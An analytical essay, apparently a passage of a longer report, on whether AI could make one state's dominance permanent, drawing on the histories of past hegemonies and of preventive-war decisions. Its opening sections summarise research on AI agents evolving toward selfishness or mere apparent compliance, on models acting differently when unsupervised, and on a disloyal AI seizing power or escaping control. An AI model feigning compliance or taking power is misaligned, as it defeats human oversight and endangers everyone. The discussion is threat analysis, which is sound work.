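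Drift could also come from competition among AI systems. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates a farming economy in which AI agents trade hops and barley to make beer and decide how much to give to humans. In the simulation, selfish variants soon take over when a population of simple altruists can drift. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of natural selection. People can favour helpful AI by restricting the rest, but once they lift the restrictions, helpfulness gradually erodes unless it still gives the AI some advantage. Very strong penalties may also favour AI that only appears to comply.

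A dominant institution could try to prevent this by suppressing variation among its systems, which is one purpose of the frequent resets. Little direct evidence exists yet about drift from one generation of AI to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that experiments in which models behave differently when they think they are unsupervised do not by themselves establish such drift.

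If B's AI escaped its control, B's government might fall without A becoming free. Finnveden and colleagues expect that such a failure would more likely leave misaligned AI ruling the world than return the world to normal politics. When A estimates how long its subjection would last, it should count only the ways B's rule could end that would also free A.

### Struggles for control inside B

AI could make it easier for people inside B to seize power, too. If a coup needs the support of twenty commanders, and each decides independently with a one-half probability of joining, the chance that all twenty join is about one in a million. If machines replace the army and obey whoever controls two key offices, the plotters need only two people, and the chance is one in four. The plotters would also have to trust the machines, and with few loyal people left to check them, a disloyal AI could have its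 own chance to take over.

B could make its AI loyal to a constitution instead of a person, so that it would refuse to take part in a coup. But someone has to write and install that constitution, and until then every faction in B faces a version of A's problem. Whoever controls the AI when the order becomes permanent may keep control forever, and no faction can reliably promise to share power afterwards. The more firmly the factions believe the order will be permanent, the more reason each has to act first, so B might be least stable just before its order becomes permanent.

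Suppose B's rulers have a 2% chance of falling each year, but only one fall in four ends B's dominance, because the new rulers usually maintain it. B's dominance then has a 0.5% chance of ending each year. If A loses 10 a year under B's dominance and discounts future losses at 0.1% a year, its total discounted loss is 1,667, rather than the 476 it would be if every fall ended B's dominance. At a discount rate of 3%, the loss is 286 rather than 200.

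### Does everything rot?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to a book by MacAskill, he objects that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor supremacy. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change. Bacteria were until recently thought to be immortal, and they compete constantly. Hanson argues that a permanent order would require one power to keep its values stable and also take over the world. He thinks only a sudden intelligence explosion could make that plausible, and he is sceptical that one will happen. Even if one did, he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

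Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* gives a reason why a dominant order might decay even without competitors. As programmers add features to software and adapt it to new hardware, its parts become more dependent on one another. Each change makes the next more expensive, and eventually the owners usually discard the system and start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled with age. Industries with a few large firms innovate less, and Hanson suspects that a world government might stagnate in the same way.

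However, Hanson also cites a finding that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die in a given year than young ones. If states were like firms in this respect, B would grow more slowly as it aged, but its chance of collapsing in a given year would not rise.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could take the drastic step of giving up new technology and new ideas to prevent decay. Software decays largely because people keep modifying it, so the institution could go on running old, well-tested systems. But if B did this while its rival A still had secure weapons and its own researchers, A could catch up. B could safely stop advancing only if it had already stopped everyone else from doing so.

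In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky replied to Hanson's criticism. He thinks technology could remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as sources of change, but agrees that military competition might persist. It could end if a lead of a few months gave the first developer the equivalent of centuries of progress, or if the great powers made an enforceable agreement to divide the galaxy. If competition continued, the most productive and aggressive beings might eventually prevail. That outcome might be predictable, but nothing suggests that B would win.

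### Feasible or likely?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a permanent order is feasible, but say little about whether it is likely. They do not claim it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, and they accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. In their main claim, they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution, which is very different from B imposing its rule on everyone else. In the online discussion, Finnveden accepts that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in, though those powers might also agree on a lasting compromise.

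Within those limits, and leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could stay stable that long by stagnating.

MacAskill argues that lasting effects are likely. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and those who expected to live for thousands of years would have even more reason to try. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three. Karnofsky adds that a society which rejects lock-in can still choose it later, but may then never be able to reverse it. Over a long enough period, this makes it more likely that some order will become permanent. But A needs to know whether an order B established in the next few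 decades would be permanent.

Even MacAskill expects events this century to settle only about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be. That third covers far more than one state's dominance, including human extinction and takeover by AI.

Now-or-never reasoning needs permanence to be likely. Suppose B has an even chance each of wanting a permanent order, making its AI reliable enough, and surviving its own factions until the order is complete. If these are independent, the chance of permanent dominance is one in eight. A state that discounts the future at 3% would then lose about 42 on average from permanent dominance, which could not by itself justify a war in which the state lost 100. The state would also have to worry about decades of temporary dominance. For a state that discounts at 0.1%, the average loss is 1,250, and a war with more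 than an 8% chance of preventing it would seem worthwhile. Such a patient state may be tempted to treat proof that permanence is feasible as reason enough to fight.

But if permanence is feasible, peace may also be easier to secure. AI that could enforce a constitution for a million years could also enforce a treaty. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to uphold an agreement between them, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Such an agreement could solve the commitment problem. Both sides would need reliable inspection before B became dominant, because afterwards A would have no way to insist on inspection.

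## How past hegemonies ended, and which lasted

No state has dominated the world through AI, so the only record of how long dominance lasts comes from states that led by other means. Scholars call such a state a hegemon. The word covers both ancient Rome, which ruled the whole Mediterranean, and Victorian Britain, which had the largest navy and the most factories but could not dictate terms to Russia or Germany. Most hegemons led without ever reaching dominance, so they are an imperfect guide to B.

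### Why leading states lose their lead

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that leadership becomes more expensive over time while the leader's growth slows. Rivals copy the leader's weapons and get richer, so the leader has to spend more to stay ahead. Its allies pay less than their share because they expect it to defend them anyway. Athens complained of this in the fifth century BCE, as did the British crown before the American Revolution. Soldiers also cost more in a rich country, where young people can find better-paid work, and the Romans ended up hiring mercenaries to guard their frontiers.

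Meanwhile the inventions that made the leading state rich add less and less growth, and its people come to expect more comfort and public services. The state then has to divide its income between defence, consumption and investment. Gilpin thought consumption usually takes priority, because governments find it very hard to make people accept less. Suppose a state spends 10% of its income on defence, and this spending grows by 3% a year while income grows by 1.5%. After 47 years defence takes 20% of income, and the extra 10% has to come from consumption or from the investment on which future growth depends.

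Something like this happened to the Dutch Republic, the financial and industrial leader of Europe in the mid-seventeenth century. It raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies, and the taxes made food more expensive. Workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods lost market share abroad. England overtook the Dutch Republic, though the Dutch did not become poor.

The leader's techniques also spread. Gilpin thought a state could slow this but never prevent it. Germanic tribes learned Roman ways of fighting, and the Mongols used Chinese metallurgy to conquer China. Followers can even overtake the leader, since they adopt proven methods without paying for the research and have no old factories to protect. But they must be able and willing to learn. Medieval Muslim empires made little use of artillery, and the rulers of China and Japan at times kept out advanced weapons because they feared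 armed commoners would upset the social order.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that great powers take on more military commitments than their economies can support, a condition usually called imperial overstretch. Because power is relative, a state can decline while its economy is still growing if others grow faster. Niall Ferguson argues in *Ferguson's Law* (2025) that a great power that spends more on interest on its debt than on defence risks losing that status.

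Gilpin offered these ideas as tendencies that other developments can offset, and did not test them statistically. He noted that Britain renewed itself several times over three centuries before its long decline began, and that military power took a smaller share of national income in modern times than it once had.

### Habsburg Spain

Spain looks like the clearest case of overstretch. In *The Meaning and Chronology of the Struggle*, part of the same book, Kennedy dates the Habsburg family's bid to master Europe from 1519, when Charles V became Holy Roman emperor, to 1659, when Spain acknowledged defeat. In those 140 years the Habsburgs fought France, the Ottomans, German Protestant princes, the Dutch and the English, often several at once. Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, defaulted on his debts in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. Gilpin quotes figures showing that revenue from two Spanish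 taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596. Prices more than tripled in that time, so the real increase was perhaps two thirds.

However, Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, reconstructed the accounts of Castile, Spain's dominant kingdom, for 1566 to 1596 and found its finances reasonably sound. Debt stayed at about the same multiple of revenue. Before interest, the crown ran a larger surplus than Britain did in the eighteenth century. Philip defaulted when he ran short of cash, usually after a dip in silver shipments from America. He eventually repaid 62% of what he owed after the 1575 default and 80% after the 1596 default, and his bankers soon lent to him again after the first settlement. The Armada of 1588 cost two years' revenue to build but weakened his finances only mildly.

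Spain at its height was therefore not going broke. But these accounts stop in 1596, and most of the decline came later. Drelichman (2013) describes Spain as having sunk into relative obscurity by 1700. Overstretch may still explain the decline in the seventeenth century, when Spain kept fighting for Flanders long after many Spaniards thought the war a waste. According to Kennedy, the government believed that if Spain gave up Flanders, France or the Dutch would take it and grow stronger, and Spain would lose its reputation. A hegemon that reasons like this can't easily cut its costs, because it treats every retreat as a gain for a rival.

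### Britain after its industrial lead

Britain's dominance at sea was cheap. Gilpin cites an estimate that in the 1860s Britain spent less than £30 million a year on its armed forces, which after adjusting for inflation was 1 or 2% of what the United States spent a century later. Britain could spend so little because it had industrialised first and had few serious competitors overseas.

Britain could not keep its industrial methods to itself. It banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but mills using British techniques had opened in Europe and America well before these restrictions ended. British trade then helped other countries industrialise. According to estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Kennedy used, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 9% to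 15% and America's from 15% to 32%.

Britain remained a world power for decades after this. Its trade balance worsened after 1870, but foreign investments and services such as shipping still brought in money. Its leaders mostly hoped to delay the consequences. The National Interest's *The Global Power Shift from West to East* quotes Lord Salisbury, who thought it in Britain's interest that "as little should happen as possible". The United States, an ally, eventually replaced Britain as hegemon, and the two never fought over the succession.

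The British case gives a state in A's position reason to expect that a technological lead will end, but less reason to expect it to end soon. A rival that began copying British mills in 1800 would have taken most of a century to catch up.

### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became the only superpower, a situation scholars call unipolarity. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a "unipolar moment". The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon rise to balance American power, as others had balanced earlier hegemons.

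William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that once the strongest state has enough of the world's power, other states are unwilling to bear the burden of forming a coalition against it. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) quotes Wohlforth's forecast that no state was likely to be able to challenge the United States "for many decades". Even Kennedy, who had expected American decline, changed his mind. Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* quotes him as writing that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power".

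In 2006, Layne admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that he and Waltz had been wrong about the timing, and gave three reasons. Other major powers had incentives to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home. And states find it harder to balance against an existing hegemon than against one that is still rising. The last reason matters most for now-or-never reasoning, since it implies that A's chance of assembling a coalition shrinks once B is dominant.

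Layne still thought the theory was right and the end of American hegemony was only delayed. He described China's strategy as "economic prebalancing", in which a state first closes the economic and technological gap with the hegemon and postpones the arms build-up that would alarm it. He took Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that Chinese leaders feared a preventive American attack. By 2018, in *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana*, he saw American power withering.

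Scholars still disagree about whether American dominance has ended. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) concedes that the United States has become less dominant over the past 20 years, but still puts it "far, far above" every country except China, and safely above China too. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (Shifrinson, 2023) replies that the American era is over. They disagree partly about how to measure power, and a state can lead on one measure and trail on another.

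So far Wohlforth's forecast has been more accurate than Waltz's, but he predicted only that American primacy would last for decades. Nobody in this debate predicted that it would be permanent. Since leading specialists could misjudge how long the primacy of a country they had studied throughout their careers would last, A should not put much trust in anyone's estimate for an AI-powered hegemony.

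In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that unipolarity can last in a nuclear world, depending on the leader's strategy. Nuclear weapons may help it last, because a state that feels safe from conquest has less need to challenge the leader. This kind of hegemony lasts partly because rivals keep their deterrents, so we can infer little from its durability about what would happen if B tried to take those deterrents away.

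### Rivals that never recovered

Theories about balancing rest largely on evidence from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) presented eight case studies of international systems outside modern Europe, together covering more than 2,000 years. Balancing failed often enough that they rejected any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. It failed when states left the fighting to one another or misjudged which neighbour was most dangerous. The limit on a conqueror was often its own inability to govern what it had taken, or the arrival of new states from outside the region.

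Ancient China, the subject of Victoria Tin-bor Hui's chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), is the starkest example. The state of Qin strengthened its army and administration through reforms that began in the 350s BCE. Its rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered the six other major states.

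The Qin dynasty collapsed 15 years later. Rebels briefly restored the old kingdoms, but the new Han dynasty reunited the country by 202 BCE, and the six states never regained lasting independence. If B's dominance ended like Qin's, historians would count it as a very short hegemony, even though A would have disappeared for good.

Rome also absorbed its rivals one at a time. It first fought Carthage, its strongest opponent in the west, in 264 BCE and destroyed the city in 146 BCE. In the east, Rhodes, Pergamum and other Greek states feared Macedon more than Rome, and around 200 BCE they asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon and eventually took over the states it had helped. It also gave many of the people it conquered a place in its army and later citizenship, so former enemies added to its strength.

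Roman politics was unstable. According to *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, 43 of 69 emperors died violently, but the murder of an emperor rarely freed a province. The western empire lasted until 476 CE, more than six centuries after the fall of Carthage, and the eastern empire until 1453.

In the nineteenth century, industrial powers conquered societies that had no time to catch up. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed around 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 soldiers. Japan industrialised within two generations of an American fleet's arrival in 1853, avoided conquest, and defeated Russia in 1905.

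Most of these conquests did not last. Nearly all of Africa was independent again by the late 1970s, after less than a century of colonial rule. But where settlers came to outnumber the earlier inhabitants, as in Australia and most of North America, the conquered peoples never got their countries back. Whether a conquest lasted seems to have depended less on the size of the technological gap than on whether the conqueror still needed the local population. Colonial governments relied on local workers, clerks and soldiers, who could strike or rebel. A conqueror with AI and robots might not need them, which would make its rule more like settler rule in Australia than British rule in Nigeria.

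Over the very long run, power has become more concentrated. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculates an "effective number" of political entities, which gives more weight to large ones. Measured by area, this number fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years. At that average rate, it would reach one in about 1,500 years. Such a slow trend is little help to A in predicting the next decade, but it is evidence against the idea that the world always returns to many equal states.

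### How long empires last

Rein Taagepera also compiled the dates of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Samuel Arbesman used them in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) and found an average lifespan of about 220 years. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) did the same for 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found an average of 298 years, though half lasted 210 years or less.

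In both samples, lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, so an empire that has lasted 300 years is about as likely to fall in the next year as one that has lasted 30. The yearly chance of falling, called the hazard rate h, is one divided by the average lifespan.

| Average lifespan | Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
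| 298 years (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 71% | 19% | 3% |

With a hazard rate of 0.34% and a discount rate of 3%, A would lose about 300 from B's dominance, compared with 333 if it were permanent. At a discount rate of 0.1%, A would lose about 2,300, compared with 10,000. The fact that all these empires fell therefore makes almost no difference to the impatient state's expected loss.

The exponential curve fits less well for the longest-lived empires, which matter most to the question of permanence. It predicts that about six of Ciliberti's 168 empires would last at least 1,000 years, and five did. But two of those, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, while the curve predicts only 0.2 empires lasting that long. The excess could be due to chance or generous dating, or it could be a sign that a few states become unusually hard to destroy.

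Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, they studied 324 premodern states using methods from research on human ageing. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. If B's dominance followed this pattern, the average hazard rate would overstate A's chance of release in the first decades, the period an impatient government cares about.

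MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires a regime's risk of ending to keep falling as it ages. Neither pattern shows this, so these samples give no sign that past rulers learned to make their power steadily safer.

The shorter-lived empires also gave little warning. Ciliberti measured each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their largest size and stayed there until they collapsed. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first. A therefore could not conclude from B's undiminished strength that B's end was far away, though A would be unwise to plan on a sudden collapse.

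These averages depend on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti's data count each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire, but the Roman Empire as one long-lived entity and the Byzantine Empire as another. The choice of cases can also be unsystematic. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities* reports selecting its 46 societies partly by intuition, looking for ones whose size could be reconstructed.

A harder problem is that such a sample includes only empires that have ended. Their average lifespan would be finite even if some other empire were going to last forever. The absence of ancient survivors is better evidence that permanent empires are rare. If 5% of empires had been permanent, about nine founded alongside these 168 should still exist. If we treat the 168 as a fair sample of all empires and none has survived, a standard statistical rule puts the share of permanent ones below about 2%, with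 95% confidence. That limit applies only to empires run by people without AI.

Most of these empires also had strong neighbours, whereas a dominant B would not. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, as their elites grew too numerous for the positions available, and other states annexed the rest. If the same shares applied to real empires, removing every foreign threat would cut the hazard rate from 0.34% to about 0.1% and raise the average lifespan to around 1,000 years.

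But the largest empires in the simulation had almost no rivals able to conquer them, and all of them collapsed from within. Eliminating the last rivals of such an empire would hardly change its risk of collapse at any given time. To last, B would have to solve its internal problems, and an AI-run state would have different problems from a farming society.

### Which causes of decline would AI remove?

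AI seems most likely to reduce the cost of control. Gilpin's hegemons had to pay soldiers more as their societies grew richer, and the conquerors Wohlforth and colleagues studied often could not administer what they had won. Machines that did the work of soldiers, police and clerks would ease both problems. But B would have a new expense if it had to stop everyone else from building advanced AI. The White House report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026) cites estimates that the price of using AI is falling at least ninefold a year. If the cost of developing a dangerous system fell at even a fraction of that rate, B would have to watch a growing number of people who could afford one.

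Faster growth would also ease the competition between consumption, investment and defence, at least for a while. Gilpin observed that people quarrel less over their shares while total income is rising. They quarrel again when growth slows, but by then a government whose income came from machines might be able to ignore its citizens' demands. Gilpin thought the Soviet bloc already had a similar advantage, since it could hold down consumption to pay for weapons and factories, but the Soviet Union broke up ten years after his book came out.

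Diffusion is harder to judge because knowledge of AI spreads quickly but the hardware does not. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, although the underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of the total. It also cites Microsoft's finding that the best models of seven countries were within 11 months of one another, whereas British manufacturers in 1800 were decades ahead of most competitors. AI has therefore spread faster than steam power did, and B's lead would have to come from the chips or from using a short head start before it disappeared.

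Countries would still have reason to unite against a state that dominated through AI, and perhaps more reason than before, since permanent subjection is a worse prospect than an unfavourable trade treaty. But coalitions need time. Spain's enemies had 140 years to wear it down and could recover from many defeats. If B's advantage grew from modest to overwhelming in two years, its rivals might lose the chance to stop it while they were still negotiating. B can also build its own coalition. The United States has brought allies such as Japan and Qatar into Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, so some countries that might have opposed it now have a stake in its lead.

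The title of the White House report refers to the Great Divergence, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The report examines whether AI will cause a second one but excludes AGI, which makes a large difference. The highest estimate it lists for AI that can replace only some human work is a 45% increase in American output over ten years. If the United States gained all of that and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from about 25% to 33%. The report also cites Robin Hanson's estimate that AI able to do every human task could make the economy grow by 45% a year. If the United States grew at that rate while everyone else grew at 3%, it would produce more than half of the world's output in a little over three years.

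So the industrial analogy fits AGI better than it fits the AI the report discusses. But even Britain, the first country to industrialise, never ruled Germany or the United States, which were close enough behind to copy what it did. The countries that lost their independence had barely begun to industrialise. If AI follows the same pattern, a rival a few months behind B is more likely to share its dominance than to suffer under it. The greatest danger would be to countries outside the race, such as the low-income economies that accounted for less than 1% of the world's AI use in 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

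## Earlier now-or-never judgements about rising rivals

The six states that Qin conquered would have done better to fight it early and together. Many leaders since have believed they also had to act before a rival became too strong, and we can now compare what they feared with what happened.

### The end of the atomic monopoly

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes American policymakers, officers and scientists as obsessed with how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, expected it to last another 20 years. According to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the achievement. But by July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest.

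The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA had repeated this forecast. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, notes that the agency's analysts gave the 1953 date again three days before Truman announced the test. They had failed to consider secret reports about a factory in eastern Germany that made distilled calcium, which is needed to produce uranium metal. The CIA's director later said that the error was only a "few months", as the National Security Archive recounts. The test came about ten months before the agency's earliest possible date and nearly four years before its most probable one.

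Some officers wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a secret memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. Ofstie also advised the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 that board urged the country to revise its idea of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the paragraphs containing this advice for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. Gentile counts the board's advice as support for preventive war, though much of what the board wrote would also fit a pre-emptive attack on an enemy about to strike.

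General Orvil Anderson went further, arguing that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force would be self-defence. On that definition, almost any hostile country's arms programme could justify an attack. After Anderson recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post. Shortly before, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

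### What Bertrand Russell proposed

Many writers have said that the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three things this might mean. Russell might have wanted the West to attack the Soviet Union outright. He might have wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, expecting the threat to work. Or he might have wanted the West to make the same threat, expecting a refusal.

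Perkins finds that Russell never proposed a simple attack. In a letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly supported threatening the Soviets with war and thought they would probably give way. He became less hopeful in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. That May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he still favoured the threat but did not think the Russians would yield without war.

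In November 1948 Bertrand Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet policy did not change, the choice would be between war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. He preferred the first. When newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, he denied it, but in 1959 he told the BBC it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* concludes that he intended the threat of war to prevent one, and that errors in his later accounts made him look as though he had something to hide.

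The difference between a threat and an attack matters morally, but Russell's threat was still a gamble. If he thought there was an 80% chance that the Soviets would yield, he was proposing to accept a one-in-five chance of atomic war. His list of choices at Westminster School also left out the actual outcome, in which the Soviet Union got the bomb and the two sides coexisted. Perkins points out that Russell had considered something similar in 1945, when he described an American-led alliance that would protect its members against aggression.

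### Why Truman and Eisenhower declined

The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs concluded that even an atomic attack on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Holloway. Gentile reports that the committee expected such an attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but thought it might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. The Soviet army could also overrun much of Western Europe. The United States therefore had too few bombs to impose its terms during its monopoly, and by the time it had hundreds, the monopoly was over.

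Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". The Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* says moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason for American restraint. Another reason was the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. It is hard to say how much the moral objection mattered, because Truman never had to weigh it against a plan that looked likely to work.

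In April 1950, after the Soviet test, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy led by the State Department's Paul Nitze, warned that the Soviets would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. It rejected preventive war, but *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) shows that its drafters wanted enough military superiority to push the Soviet Union back without fighting, rather than merely contain it. Nitze accepted that this meant "taking increased risks of general war". The rearmament took two years, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

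In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. Gilbert mentions in the radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent* that a committee under General James Doolittle also considered the problem that year and suggested giving the Soviets a deadline to come to terms. But in 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By the end of that year his government had settled on a defensive strategy and formally rejected preventive war.

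Scholars disagree about how close the country came. Trachtenberg once thought preventive-war thinking was rare, but his research changed his mind. In a 2012 discussion of one of Trachtenberg's books (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Richard Betts finds him a little too sympathetic to the idea. Robert Jervis cautions that leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies, which is a reason not to treat every warlike memo as evidence of a plan.

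The Soviet Union's new power did last, and Russia can still destroy American cities. But this power did not allow the Soviet Union to rule the United States, and the two countries never fought the war that advocates of early action thought inevitable.

### Germany in 1914

German leaders faced a similar forecast in 1914 and accepted war. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways to mobilise faster, and planned to finish around 1917. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that in two or three years Germany would not be able to cope with Russia. He wanted a preventive war while Germany could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the decisions of July 1914, but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

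The war killed about two million German soldiers and ended the monarchy. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year Moltke had expected it to become too strong. The war did much to cause that collapse, so the collapse does not prove him wrong about Russia's prospects in peacetime. Russia did eventually become stronger than Germany, and its army took Berlin in 1945. Moltke may have been right about the trend and still have recommended a policy that left Germany worse off.

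### China's bomb, 1960–1964

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his experts did. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) cites an adviser's recollection that Kennedy expected the first Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In July 1963 he had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether the Soviets would act against the Chinese programme or let the Americans do so. Khrushchev was not interested, and thought nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

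American officials then considered acting without him. They discussed with Taiwan's security chief whether to fly in 300 to 500 commandos, though Kennedy doubted that the planes would get through. The Joint Chiefs prepared a conventional bombing plan, but it required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department became the first civilian official to analyse the case for an attack in detail. He had already argued that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter attacks and would remain far weaker than the United States. He estimated that a strike would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might not know where all the targets were. But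 Johnson did see a large benefit in removing India's most immediate reason to build its own bomb.

George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson had underestimated both this benefit and the danger. He pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States much more than it would hurt China.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided it would be better to let China test its bomb than to attack without provocation, and he agreed. An election was weeks away, and he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. After the Soviets turned down one more approach, China carried out the test on 16 October.

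The test showed how little the Americans had known. In August the CIA had predicted that China would not be ready until after the end of the year, because it expected a plutonium bomb and thought the only source of plutonium was a reactor at Baotou. China used uranium instead. The plant at Lanzhou had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January, although Robert Johnson's study in April described it as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete. A commando raid on Baotou alone that spring would have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

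China has kept its nuclear weapons ever since, but it did not use them to conquer its neighbours, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good, which seems too confident. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998, so the fear that the bomb would spread across Asia was partly justified. But a delay of four or five years probably would not have prevented that spread.

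### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. His government argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over the city. The deadline for attacking therefore came long before Iraq could have had a bomb.

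Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005) that the strike did little to delay Iraq. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, since French technicians and international inspectors would be present. The attack may also have made Saddam Hussein more determined. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one afterwards. She also found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

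The strike may therefore have made a bomb harder for Iraq to build, but also led Iraq to put much more effort into building one. Its defenders can still say that without it, Saddam might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, because nobody knows whether he would have ordered a weapons programme if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the years of inspections that followed eventually stopped the programme.

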